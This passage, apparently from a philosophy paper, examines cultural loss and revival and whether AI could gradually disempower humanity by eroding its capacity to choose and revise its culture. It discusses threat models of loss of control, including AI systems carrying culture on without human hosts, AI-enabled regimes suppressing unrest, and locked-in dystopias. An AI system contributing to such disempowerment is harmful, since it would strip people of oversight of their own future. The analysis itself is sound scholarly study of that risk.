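There were records, however. According to *Breathing new life into language*, an account by a member of the tribe, the linguist David Costa found a vast archive of the language during his doctoral research, and Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe with a new master's degree in linguistics, set out to learn it. Baldwin and Olds recall in *Current perspectives on awakening languages* that, in the 1990s, even people who worked on revitalising languages mostly assumed that a language dies with its last speakers. Miami people now speak Myaamia to varying degrees. Leonard reports that at the end of a youth camp in 2007, one participant asked how they could be speaking it if it was a dead language.

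Leonard argues in Anthropology News that a language isn't irretrievably lost as long as it has documentation and a community that claims it, so he prefers to call such languages "sleeping". "Extinct" suggests that the loss is categorically irreversible, meaning that nobody can ever undo it, whereas "sleeping" means only that nobody speaks the language now. Experts called Myaamia extinct in good faith and for what looked like an obvious reason, but they were wrong.

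"Sleeping" may be a slightly misleading word, since it suggests that the language would return unchanged. Today's speakers all learned Myaamia as a second language and are more comfortable in English, and they use it in ways that suit their present lives. Leonard doesn't see this as a defect. In his view, outsiders treat Native American cultures as authentic only when they match an image of the past, and some people, including linguists, still call the language extinct while Miami people are speaking it. The Endangered Languages Project's *Miami-Illinois* entry classes it as "awakening".

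Rhianwen Daniel argues in *The cultural case for saving endangered languages* that keeping foreign elements out of a language can help a culture withstand colonialism, and that speakers feel more at home in such a language. This argument for purism has some force for Myaamia, because the foreign elements would come from English, the language that displaced it. But the learners have to weigh that against the chance of speaking Myaamia at all, and they should be the ones to decide.

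The gap between the last speakers and the first learners lasted perhaps a generation for Myaamia and about eighteen centuries for Hebrew. The length of the gap seems to have mattered less than the quality of the records. Outsiders can make good enough records. Babbel reports that the Barngarla, an Aboriginal people in South Australia, are reclaiming their language with the help of a dictionary that a German Lutheran wrote in 1844. These cases all went well, and they leave out the languages that disappeared before anybody wrote them down, which nobody is reviving.

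### What a copy lacks

Even if people restore something well, it may be worth less than what they lost. *Faking Nature* (Elliot, 1982) argues this with the example of a mining company that wants to dig up sand dunes and promises to put everything back afterwards. Elliot calls the company's view the restoration thesis, which holds that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying the original.

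Elliot grants that the company could restore the land so perfectly that no inspection would ever show that anyone had mined there, but he still objects. If someone promised you a Vermeer for your birthday and then gave you an exact replica of one that no longer exists, it wouldn't help much to hear that nobody can see the difference, because the difference is in where the painting came from. An opponent will say that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable. Elliot answers that this assumes a thing's origin doesn't count, which is the point in dispute. He also thinks people can lose something without knowing it, as you would if somebody secretly swapped your Vermeer for a perfect replica, however happy you were with it.

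Elliot thinks that even a forest that grows back by itself lacks the right continuity with the forest that stood there before. He doesn't think this settles what to do, because the lost value is one among several and the mine may sometimes be worth the loss.

Elliot values the forest partly because nobody made it, a reason that can't apply to culture, which people made. His argument about continuity with the past does apply, but unevenly. A copy of a Vermeer is a fake because the painting is a single object, but someone who sings a song correctly has sung the song itself. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, whom Elliot cites on forgery, drew this distinction between painting and music. Words are like songs in this respect, so a Miami child who says a Myaamia word has said the real word.

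A revived language lacks the unbroken chain of people who learned it from one another. Yet its records go back to people who spoke it, and its learners are often their descendants. It is a bit like a forest replanted with seed from the old trees. Elliot would probably value such a forest less than the original but more than a plastic one.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects Elliot's comparison of restoration with forgery. He thinks Elliot's paper instead supports a distinction between malicious restoration, where people use the promise of repair to excuse the damage, and restoration that repairs damage already done. Both kinds could occur in culture. If an AI company argued that local storytelling could safely die out because the company had recorded every story, it would be using the restoration thesis to excuse the loss. Miami people who learn Myaamia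 from old records are repairing damage already done.

### Cherishing what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, and holds that this bias can be right even if something more valuable could replace them. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, as with a grandmother's recipe that is no better than the one in the cookbook. Cohen's view is close to Sunstein's worry about losing what is qualitatively distinctive.

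Philosophy, et cetera (2008) sets out the argument that if anything is worth cherishing, caring only about the amount of value in the world leaves something out. If something is worth cherishing, we must have reason to regret its destruction as such. Someone who cares only about the amount of value can only regret that nobody replaced the thing with something as good. Cohen points out that we can say "I shall value this until something better comes along", but it makes no sense to promise to *cherish* it on those terms.

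The bias isn't absolute, according to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and philosophers disagree about what explains it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) argues that people who want to maximize value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) bases the reason to preserve things on attachment, because things become part of people's lives and breaking that attachment hurts.

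If Quigley is right, the reason presumably weakens as the people attached to the old stories die. After two generations, nobody in town A misses the stories, so nobody suffers from their absence. Historical significance would last longer, since a story can be significant to people who have only just found it in a notebook.

Cohen gives a strong argument against letting a valued practice go, but it is much less help to people who want one back, because it favours whatever exists now. By the time the builder finds the notebook, the companions' stories are the existing ones, and people who grew up with them may cherish them. Replacing them with the older stories because those seem better would be the trade that Cohen warns against. Similarly, the settlers who revived Hebrew gave up Yiddish and the other languages they had brought with them.

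### Cultures and species

Jürgen Habermas (1994), in *Multiculturalism*, rejects the common idea that languages and customs are like endangered species that somebody ought to save. He was replying to the philosopher Charles Taylor, who wanted to allow states such as Quebec to secure a culture's survival for all future generations.

Habermas argues that a culture, unlike an animal species, normally continues only by convincing the people who grow up in it to take it over and carry it on for themselves. A state can make this possible, and he accepts both subsidies and the "rights to cultural membership" that the philosopher Will Kymlicka defends. But the state can't guarantee the result, because a guarantee would take away people's freedom to accept or reject a tradition, and they need that freedom to make it their own. Town B, where the children hear every old story and can't change a word,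 has something like this guarantee.

He adds that the urban culture of the nineteenth century kept some of its features only by transforming itself. Even a majority culture under no threat stays alive by taking in foreign influences and sometimes breaking with its own traditions. He says movements that try to keep an old way of life unchanged are themselves modern, since they react to modern upheaval and imitate something that has already fallen apart.

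In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron warned that real communities don't come ready-packaged, and that their loyalties consist as much of old hatreds as of old traditions. His *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* takes up Karl Popper's argument that it is futile and inauthentic to try to revive the feeling that tribal customs are simply binding, because people who know how other societies live have already learned to look critically at their own. Waldron thinks that today's defenders of cultural identity make many of the mistakes Popper criticized.

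Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, argues that preserving a culture so that the group continues to exist is permissible and even praiseworthy, and that it can be a duty as part of resisting colonialism and racism. Habermas also accepts that endangered indigenous cultures have special moral reasons on their side, because a majority took over their country.

The case of Myaamia shows the limits of these objections. Habermas objects to guarantees, and no state has guaranteed that Miami children will speak Myaamia. The children can refuse, and presumably some do. Waldron's charge of inauthenticity applies to people who pretend that a revived custom has the unquestioned authority it once had. A Miami parent who says "we lost this, and we decided to learn it again" isn't pretending anything. The charge would apply to someone in town A who found the notebook and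 told everybody that the stories had never been lost.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a culture to survive. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, points out that cultures lack a rigid identity. People constantly rebuild them, and they always contain elements of other cultures. He compares two supermarkets, one with more kinds of soup and the other with more brands of fewer kinds. Nobody can say which offers more variety without first deciding which differences matter. We have to make the same decision before we can say whether the old culture of town A still exists.

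### When an AI model imitates a lost style

Suppose nobody practises a certain style of singing any more, and somebody trains an AI model on the old recordings until it can produce new songs that experts can't tell from the old ones. Something has come back, since people are again listening to songs in that style. Whether the style has been restored depends on what the model does for the three things restoration needs.

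AI helps most with a culture's records. A model could search an archive, read it aloud, suggest what a damaged passage once contained, and answer a learner's questions at any hour. It could also teach people, which might matter a great deal to a small community with few teachers. It is harder for AI to help bring the culture back into use. If anyone can have a perfect song in the old style on request, there is less reason to spend years learning to sing it.

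Zuckermann's work on how revivalists' mother tongues influence a revived language points to a similar risk in using AI to fill gaps. Where the records are missing, a model trained on a huge amount of English and a little Myaamia would probably make guesses that lean towards English or a better-documented related language. A language with no native speakers has nobody to correct such mistakes from native knowledge, and once the guesses get into a textbook, the next learners may take them for evidence. Human revivalists guess too, but they can mark their guesses and argue about them.

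Elliot had long admired a stand of mountain ash, but when he discovered that people had planted it after a fire, the trees looked different to him and he valued them less. Someone who loves the new songs might feel the same on learning where they came from, though others won't mind. On Elliot's view, listeners who never find out still have something less valuable than they think.

But the songs' origin can't be the whole difference between the model and a human reviver, because a young singer who learns the style from the same recordings has no better link to the past. The difference lies more in what happens afterwards, when other people can correct the singer, copy her variations, or learn from her and then disagree with her about how the songs should go. The town could test whether the style has been restored by switching the model off. If people go on singing, the model helped to restore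 it. If they stop, the model was working as a recording that could also improvise.

### How much has to come back

Under a strict standard, a culture would count as restored only if the old state itself returned. No revival or ordinary change can meet that standard, so English would fail along with Israeli, although town B would pass.

By a looser standard, a culture is restored if people speak its language or tell its stories again, in whatever form suits them. Hebrew meets this standard on both Zuckermann's account and his critics', and Myaamia is at least on the way. Other communities could often meet it too if someone kept good records. AI makes records cheaper to produce and easier to use. By this standard, then, rather little of what AI does to a well-documented culture would be irreversible.

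The standard is most useful for particular losses. If a language was never written down or recorded, or nobody filmed how the storytellers told their stories, the loss is permanent once the last person who knows has died. A town can prevent this fairly cheaply by making records while that person is alive. In the town whose storytellers went out of business, though, the main problem was that families had stopped paying for an evening with them, and written records wouldn't have kept them working. An archive can't preserve the use of the stories, which is what AI threatens there.

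Both versions of the standard compare what people have now with what they had before, so the result is the same whether a town voted to drop its old stories after a year of debate or stopped telling them without anyone noticing.

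## What is the capacity to choose and revise a culture, and how could it be lost?

A town that votes to drop its old stories can vote a year later to take them up again, but a town that stopped telling them without noticing may not know there is anything to vote on. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished a culture's character from its structure, which is a useful starting point for describing this difference.

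A culture's character is roughly its cultural state, meaning the norms, values and customs it contains at a given time. Its structure is the cultural community itself, which offers members a range of possible lives and some idea of what each is worth. Kymlicka's example is Quebec during the Quiet Revolution of the mid-twentieth century, when French speakers loosened the Catholic Church's hold on schools and hospitals and gave up much else that had seemed to define them. In his view, the character of their culture changed dramatically while its structure survived.

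Kymlicka cares about the structure because nobody chooses a life from nothing. Bogoros (1994), in *Culture and the Abstract Individual*, illustrates this with fairy tales. A child who hears about brave princes and evil wizards learns which kinds of life exist and what other people think of them, and a child who would rather be the wizard is still choosing from the lives in the tales. Liberals want people to be able to form and revise their own plans, so they have reason to protect whatever makes this possible. Spinner-Halev (2016), in *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, sees the aim as protecting a community's ability to control its own culture, whatever that culture contains. If newcomers could outvote an indigenous people on who may own its land, that people would be losing control even if all its ceremonies continued.

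Choosing within a culture differs from revising it. Kymlicka points out that we each choose from a range of options we didn't choose. Suppose AI systems offered the people of a town ten thousand ways to live, with stories that made sense of each one, and residents could pick freely and switch often. Kymlicka's argument from choice would give little reason to object. Jeremy Waldron's reply to Kymlicka, that people need some culture but no particular one, would give even less. Yet the residents would have no say in which ways of life the AI systems offered.

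As Patten (2011) objects in *Rethinking Culture*, Kymlicka also never explains how to recognise a culture's structure apart from its character. Kymlicka hints at one possible answer, that a culture continues when its own members choose the changes and disappears when outsiders impose them. Patten tests this with the example of Misael, a legendary archer of the Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon, who moves his family to a river port because it has a better school. His children will grow up speaking Spanish among people who have no use for archery. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear even though its own members chose the changes.

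Patten concludes that the test should be who controls the upbringing of the next generation. Members of a group control a school, for example, if they hold most of its key positions or if most of its pupils come from the group's families. Quebec passes, because each generation of French speakers brought up the next. But a school where AI tutors did all the teaching could also pass, as long as the pupils were local, which suggests that Patten's test needs revising for teachers who belong to no human culture.

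A group can also control its children's upbringing completely and leave hardly any room for revision. Bogoros's example is the Hutterites, a communal Christian people who, as she describes them, consider unquestioning acceptance of their beliefs a virtue. Their way of life has meaning for them partly because members don't revise it. Kymlicka could reply that this deference belongs to the character of the culture, so its structure would survive if Hutterites stopped deferring. Bogoros thinks the distinction between character and structure fails, because the structure alone can't make anyone's choices meaningful. Whether or not she is right, we don't need to decide if a changed culture is still the same one to ask whether the people of Quebec could change theirs, and then change it again.

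### Giving up the freedom to choose

People might willingly give up the capacity to choose and revise their culture. John Stuart Mill considers a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), where he asks whether the law should enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill holds that society may not interfere with an adult merely for the adult's own good, but he would not enforce this contract. He argues that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". We let people make their own choices out of regard for their liberty, and this man would give up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice to him.

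A population that freely gave AI the final say over what its culture becomes would be doing something similar, and a few people would welcome it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) mention a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on AI. They think an ideology urging humanity to hand its goals over to AI could still attract followers.

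The main objection to Mill is that he is paternalistic here, in a book that attacks paternalism. If the man understands the contract and wants it, we would be replacing his judgement with ours. Mill's defenders can answer that he is protecting the man's later choices rather than his comfort, but this makes freedom something a person has to keep whether he wants it or not. Soldiers and monks also give up a great deal of freedom, and it is hard to say how much is too much. Mill accepts that ordinary life requires people to agree to some limits on their freedom.

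Stopping people from giving up the ability to revise their culture is less open to the charge of paternalism than stopping someone from selling himself into slavery. When a generation gives up this ability, its children lose it too, without having agreed to it. Preventing one generation from binding all later ones therefore protects other people, which Mill's harm principle allows.

But gradual disempowerment involves no contract. A family buys an AI companion, a broadcaster lays off its writers, and each could reverse its decision the following year. Mill gives a reason not to take the final step, but people can't act on it if they don't know which step is final.

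### Setting and resetting goals

Chin and colleagues treat "loss of control" to AI as a question of whether people can still get what they care about, while most writing on the subject is about whether people can constrain the AI systems. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to achieve them reliably. They describe humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

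This definition suits culture because it doesn't favour any particular goal. The word "reset" also matters, because a population that could choose a culture once and never reconsider it would be like a tourist Chin and colleagues describe. He refuses to leave his planned route to the airport although the road is blocked, and so loses the whole holiday. The ability can also fail temporarily, as with a patient in a coma or a deadlocked parliament. Or people can keep setting goals while the goals get worse, as with researchers who gradually move from trying to do good work to trying to publish as many papers as possible, an example Chin and colleagues also cite.

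The definition is harder to apply to humanity than to a tourist. Chin and colleagues admit that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people arguing with and imitating one another. Some critics say that people never had control and so can't lose it.

Chin and colleagues offer the ozone layer as a case where humanity did act like a single agent. Scientists found that the layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. This was unusually easy because scientists could measure the harm and trace it to a few products. The abolition of slavery is a closer example of cultural change. Over roughly a century, people turned against a practice that most societies had accepted, and passed lasting laws against it nearly everywhere. So the capacity exists, but it worked slowly and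 unevenly long before AI, and any claim that AI has destroyed it should be judged against that record.

### Five abilities

Suppose the children of a town spend their evenings with AI companions that always agree with them, and gradually stop arguing with one another. The adults think children should learn to disagree without falling out. To change the situation, the adults would have to notice it, compare it with something else, know how to raise children differently, act together, and keep the new arrangement going.

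**Noticing.** When everyone watched the same television programme, a critic could watch it too and complain, but AI companions say different things to each child in private, so nobody hears more than a small part of what children are hearing. A check can also miss the people who matter most. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that decides which routes to cut using data from its timetable app, which leaves out elderly passengers who don't use the app. People have always missed some changes in their culture. The ability to notice would be lost if a change that people would care about could run for a generation without anyone being able to detect it and be heard.

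Adults who notice a change in their culture need something to compare it with, such as another town, a grandparent's memories, or a foreign country where children often argue. AI could remove these points of comparison by making places more alike. Chin and colleagues worry about dependence on a few similar models and cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses that buy access to language models. That figure covers business customers, so it is little evidence of what children hear from AI at home, though the same concentration could arise there. An archive of other ways of life would help only partly, because reading about a good argument doesn't give a child the experience of having one. People would lose the ability to compare once they could no longer find and try out a way of life that AI hadn't shaped in the same direction.

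**Making something else.** Somebody has to know how to run a debating club or settle a quarrel, and people learn these things mostly by watching others do them. The storytellers who retired left nobody to learn from, so their craft was hard to restart. People can recover a skill faster when others still have it. The payments company Klarna handed much of its customer service to an AI system, found that quality dropped in difficult cases, and committed to hiring people again, which it could do because plenty of people still knew the work. AI can also spread skill, for example by letting an amateur make a film that once needed a studio. Not everyone in a town needs to be skilled, but this ability would be gone when too few people could make an alternative that others would use, and nobody was left to teach them.

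**Coordinating.** A family can switch off its AI companion, but then its child is the only one in the class without one. Every parent might be willing to switch theirs off if the others did, but they have to talk to find that out. If AI systems carry most of the town's conversation, whoever runs those systems can influence which complaints spread. AI could also help people coordinate. Chin and colleagues mention ranking systems that favour posts with support on both sides of a divide, and AI tools that help large groups deliberate. The clearest sign that this capacity had been lost would be a large majority that wanted a change for years and had no way to bring it about.

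The capacity to choose a culture includes the ability to make a choice last. The town's evening ban on AI companions can fail if the children go to the next town, which has no ban. Competition can also undermine a choice. In the storytelling example, a subsidy for one generation was enough, because the human tellers' price then fell to 10 an evening while the AI storyteller cost 20. If the price of AI storytelling kept falling and reached 5, the town would have to pay 5 an evening for ever, though it might still think this worthwhile. Amish congregations in North America decide together which technologies to accept, and they have kept up such choices for generations despite the convenience their neighbours enjoy. The ability to make choices last would be lost if every choice that ran against what AI systems promote collapsed within a few years, whatever people did to support it.

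Lacking any one of these abilities can leave the town stuck, although outsiders can sometimes supply the missing one. A visitor may notice what the residents don't, or a neighbouring town may send a teacher.

### Having the ability and using it

The Amish show that a group can have this capacity while its individual members have little of it. An Amish farmer can't decide alone to buy a car and remain in good standing, but his congregation can discuss and change the rules. Conversely, every parent in the town with the companions may be a sharp critic, and the town may still be unable to do anything. Chin and colleagues stress that a statement about control has to specify who has it and at what level, since a delivery company can control its deliveries without controlling how each driver steers.

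For individuals, it matters a great deal whether they can leave their culture. Mill disapproved of polygamy among the Mormons of his day but thought outsiders should leave them alone, provided that anyone who was unhappy could go. A Hutterite who has doubts has a larger society to go to. If AI reshaped every culture at once, dissatisfied individuals would have nowhere else to go and would have to change the culture they were in.

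People can also have an ability without using it. Chin and colleagues distinguish the range of responses a system has from the range it uses. In one of their cases, Starbucks in South Korea launched a promotion in May 2026 for a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, in which soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters. According to the company's investigation, a generative AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval, and some signed without opening the attachments. Any of them could probably have recognised the date, as members of the public did at once, but they failed to use that ability. The public organised a boycott, and the company dismissed its chief executive.

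A population that never rejects anything AI offers may therefore be content or helpless, and it would behave the same way in either case. Finding out which requires a trial. In the earlier example, the children saw no reason to bring the storytellers back. If they have spent time with human storytellers and still prefer the AI, they have the capacity to revise their culture and are choosing not to. If they have never met a human storyteller, they can't compare, and we can infer much less from their satisfaction.

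### The check that needed no decision

Until now, human cultures have also had a check that required none of the five abilities. Ideas and practices depended on people to carry them on, and people changed them just by living with them. A parent bored by a long story shortened it, a singer who forgot a verse made one up, and a convert who found the rules unbearable left. The Shakers, an American Christian sect whose members don't have children, could continue only while they won converts, and at most a handful of them remain. Their practice of celibacy declined for lack of people, without anyone having to judge whether celibacy for everyone was good for a society.

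The check could also favour good practices. Chin and colleagues cite the sociologist Rodney Stark's account that Christians in the third century nursed victims of the Plague of Cyprian while their pagan neighbours abandoned the sick. More people survived where Christians gave care, and the religion gained followers.

The check is old and crude, and AI wouldn't remove it all at once. Companies that sell AI-made culture still need customers, so a song that nobody could stand would fail. But a song only has to hold a listener's attention for a few minutes, and no longer has to appeal to someone enough that they learn it, sing it to a child and defend it to the neighbours. Chin and colleagues similarly point out that companies tune the systems that choose which posts people see for engagement, rather than for what users would endorse on reflection.

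Losing a practice such as storytelling leaves one gap in a culture, and people may fill it with something better. Losing this check affects every later practice, including whatever replaces storytelling, because it changes how practices survive or disappear. It also makes the five abilities more important, because a harmful custom that AI systems carry on won't die out for lack of people to practise it, so somebody has to notice it and stop it deliberately. People who kept all five abilities might do this well, and could even do better than the old check, which often took generations and led to deaths.

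### Does the loss conceal itself?

Sahoo argues that people can't rely on noticing when something is wrong with their culture. They judge it by what they want and admire, which the culture itself taught them. So if AI shifts the culture, it also shifts the standard by which people judge it, and the culture still seems to meet that standard. He calls this the reflexivity problem. He concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections are not enough protection, because they all depend on somebody feeling that something is wrong.

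Sahoo defines memetic capture as a condition in which people can no longer recognise what has happened to them, so if it were complete, no one would write a paper about it. He can reply that it hasn't happened yet or has happened only in part, and his remedy depends on one of these being true. He proposes permanent assemblies of citizens, drawn by lot, that would set binding rules for new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them. Such assemblies are useful only if ordinary people can still judge culture well. Members of the early assemblies probably could, but members of an assembly forty years later would have grown up under the earlier rules, and Sahoo's argument would apply to them as well.

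Mill faced a version of this problem in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). His opponents said that women accepted the rule of men. Mill answered that upbringing trained women from their earliest years to accept it, so their acceptance proved little, which is close to Sahoo's argument. But his first answer was simpler: a great many women did not accept it and were saying so. Their culture had shaped only part of what they wanted, and over the following century they and their successors changed the law and a good deal of opinion.

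Several things kept the blindness partial in that case, and they would also limit it with AI. People grow up at different times and places, so some remember an alternative or live in one. Some wants depend little on culture, such as the wish for sleep or for freedom from pain, and loneliness can trouble people even when others in their culture say they are fine. A single person's values also conflict. A father may love the companions' stories and still be uneasy that his daughter can't sit through a dull afternoon, and he doesn't need a standard from outside his culture to feel this.

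Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will change culture faster than people can adapt, but that speed would also make the change easier to notice. If it takes ten years, every adult will remember what came before, so people are very unlikely to be completely blind to it. A drift over a century would be much easier to miss, though it would also leave more time to respond. A change too fast for people to resist is therefore unlikely to go unnoticed.

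People could become completely blind to the loss of a particular value, and in a place with few outside contacts this could last for a generation or more. For the blindness to cover a whole culture, the change would have to reach everybody, move slowly enough for living memory to fade, and leave no older value that could conflict with the new ones. Concentration among AI companies would make it easier for a change to reach everybody. More likely, some people would see the loss but be unable to explain it to the rest. They could still notice and compare values, but would have trouble coordinating.

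Sahoo's argument also treats complaints about AI-made culture as evidence of harm, while allowing that happiness with it may be a product of capture. Because both reactions can be counted in the argument's favour, neither is enough to show whether people have been captured. Anyone who says that a contented population has lost its judgement therefore needs other evidence, for instance that its members have had no chance to try an alternative.

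### Does it matter whether people lose their skills?

Writers on gradual disempowerment disagree about whether the decline of human skills is one of its causes. Sahoo (2026) argues in a second paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, that it is a necessary link in the process. Institutions that use advanced AI come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they skip it. People then get less practice and become worse at deliberating, which makes skipping it look even more sensible. For example, an economist who could forecast a crisis leaves an office that never lets her finish a forecast. Once skills fall below a certain level, rebuilding them would take years of funding that institutions prefer to spend on immediate emergencies.

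In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and an assured share of attention goes to high-impact problems. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly capacity decays, so they aren't estimates of how long a real institution would take. The online essay *The Comfort Trap* raises a similar worry, that perfectly obedient AI would shrink the skills people exercise while making life easier, which would hide the loss. An article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* warns that relying on AI can weaken basic knowledge and the ability to diagnose problems.

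On another account, people could lose their influence while keeping all their skills. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger thezvi, describes people voluntarily giving AI systems more and more power until the AIs control the future, even if those systems do what their users and developers want. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes machines displacing people because the machines are more competitive. Handloom weavers in early nineteenth-century Britain lost their livelihoods to power looms in this way, though they were still excellent weavers.

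Skills can also survive when nobody needs them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still study chess and play one another. The skill survives because chess players care that a person is playing. It is less clear that many readers will care whether a person wrote the news, or that voters will care whether a person drafted the budget.

The weavers lost influence without losing skill, so skill loss isn't a necessary cause of disempowerment. But it does make influence much harder to regain. If governments had decided to protect handweaving while the weavers were alive, they would have needed only money, whereas fifty years later they would also have needed teachers. Sahoo's chain therefore explains why people stay disempowered more convincingly than how they become so. The decline in skills may also have begun before AI, perhaps because of poor schooling, in which case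 taking the AI away would not bring the skills back.

The two accounts recommend different remedies. If judgement deteriorates without use, people should practise it. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Sahoo proposes that some important decisions should always require human deliberation, however slow, partly to preserve the ability. If the problem is competition instead, practice alone would make people better at debating without giving them influence. A school debating club would have this limit, as would a public consultation that officials may ignore. Sahoo's rule would also help if competition is the problem, but only because it reserves the actual decision for people.

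## Which loss matters for gradual disempowerment?

A people can lose its earlier culture, its capacity to revise its culture, both, or neither. The table gives an example of each combination and a verdict on what it would mean if all of humanity were in that position permanently.

| Earlier culture | Capacity to revise culture | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | A choir sings the same hymns every year because its members vote for them | No loss |
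| Lost | Kept | Town A, where people have forgotten the old stories but can invent new ones and turn off the AI companions | A real loss, but no existential catastrophe |
| Kept | Lost | Town B, where an AI system recites the old stories and nobody can change them | An existential catastrophe, if people could otherwise have made something much better |
| Lost | Lost | A town where AI systems write mainly for one another, and residents can neither follow nor influence the result | An existential catastrophe on the same condition, with more to mourn |

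Town B is the least obvious case, because its people still have everything their grandparents had. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes his view that locking in the present would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at once, but the long-term result may be terrible. If someone in 1700 had found a way to preserve every European custom permanently, no custom would have been lost, but slavery would still be legal.

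In practice nobody could be certain that a loss of capacity would last, but it is more likely to last if the earlier culture is lost too. The old stories in town B mention other ways of living, and a child might get ideas from them. The residents of the last town in the table have nothing like these stories to compare their lives with.

### Vibrant and marginalized

Kulveit and colleagues instead distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the economy, relative disempowerment means that people may stay rich or get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

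For culture, they compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose cultures they consider livelier than ever in several respects. Artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work, people share cultural knowledge more widely online, and tribes have closer ties with one another. Yet these cultures are marginal within the surrounding states. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position, with more and better human art than before but most cultural life taking place outside it. Human creators would serve niche markets or direct AI systems from a distance. Some would work mainly to please AI audiences, much as people now make videos to suit a recommendation algorithm.

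These peoples don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. Many have lost languages and ceremonies. They can still revise their own culture, as the Miami people did when they took up the Myaamia language again. But they mostly can't influence the much larger culture around them, which reaches their children through schools, television and phones whatever the community decides. People may therefore keep full control of their own customs and still have very little say over the culture they have to live in, which the example of the two towns doesn't show.

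The comparison has weaknesses as a forecast. Governments forced Indigenous peoples into their position, rather than drawing them in with cheap and pleasant products. They took their land and, in the United States and Canada, sent their children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Indigenous activists can also persuade the people who make up the surrounding culture, take them to court or outvote them with allies. If AI systems produced most of that culture, activists could perhaps do this only with the companies and governments that run the systems. However, humanity would start from a far stronger position, since people own all the AI systems at the outset.

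Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", although it would leave people far less able to steer how culture develops. They say that relative disempowerment in the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. The same reasoning seems to apply to culture. The most charitable explanation for the difference is that people who are far less able to steer culture still have some ability to do so, whereas in the economic case they would have lost nearly all their ability to direct resources.

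Absolute disempowerment in culture takes two forms, and both include a loss of capacity. In one, culture changes so fast that people can't understand what AI systems produce and no longer benefit from it. In the other, culture harms people. Most people become a resource in cultural battles they barely understand, and AI-made stimuli far stronger than today's social media reliably override their judgement.

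A comfortable population with no say over its culture would be only relatively disempowered, since nobody is worse off in absolute terms. But it would have lost as much capacity to change its culture as a miserable population with no say. The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment is therefore about how people fare, and whether they can change anything is a separate question.

### The argument from lost potential

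The claim that cultural change could be an existential catastrophe without extinction needs an argument roughly like this:

1. An outcome in which humanity survives is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.
2. Humanity's potential depends on which futures people can still reach and how good those futures are.
3. People who have forgotten their earlier culture but can still revise the one they have can reach futures about as good as before, though few of those futures will contain the old culture.
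4. People who can't revise their culture get whatever future the other forces acting on it produce.
5. If AI systems carry culture on without needing people, those forces will probably produce a future much worse for people than the one they could have made.
6. So losing an earlier culture isn't enough for an existential catastrophe, while permanently losing the capacity to revise culture probably is.

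Someone who shares Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things can accept the third step, because the future can still be very good even though a new story doesn't make up for an old one that people cherished. The step would fail only if one culture contained most of the value humanity could ever achieve, and hardly anyone believes that about a culture other than their own.

The fifth step is the one that depends on evidence, and the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* supports it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has suited people tolerably well because it depended on them as hosts. If that is right, there is no particular reason to expect an unsteered culture without human hosts to turn out well. This step is weaker for as long as companies still have to please paying customers.

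### Dystopias that nobody, somebody or everybody wants

Ord calls a surviving civilisation locked into a terrible form an "unrecoverable dystopia", and he separates three kinds according to who wants it.

In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they live in, but they can't coordinate to change it. The blogger Scott Alexander invented an extreme case with two rules. Everybody must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everybody must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, and each of them keeps it going out of fear of the others. They still know what is wrong and what would be better, but losing the ability to act together is enough to trap them.

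An enforced dystopia is one that a small group wants and imposes on everyone else. Here it is less clear that humanity has lost the capacity to revise its culture, because the rulers can still revise it. Most people would still call this a catastrophe, so the argument depends on the capacity being widely shared, not just held by a few. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could make such a regime possible by predicting and stopping unrest before it starts, which would remove the threat of revolt that has restrained rulers for millennia.

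The hardest case is the desired dystopia, where people want the world they have but are badly mistaken about it. Ord's examples, quoted by Convergence Analysis, include worlds where people never recognise some key form of harm or injustice, lock in a single fundamentalist religion, or replace themselves with machines that can't feel anything without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

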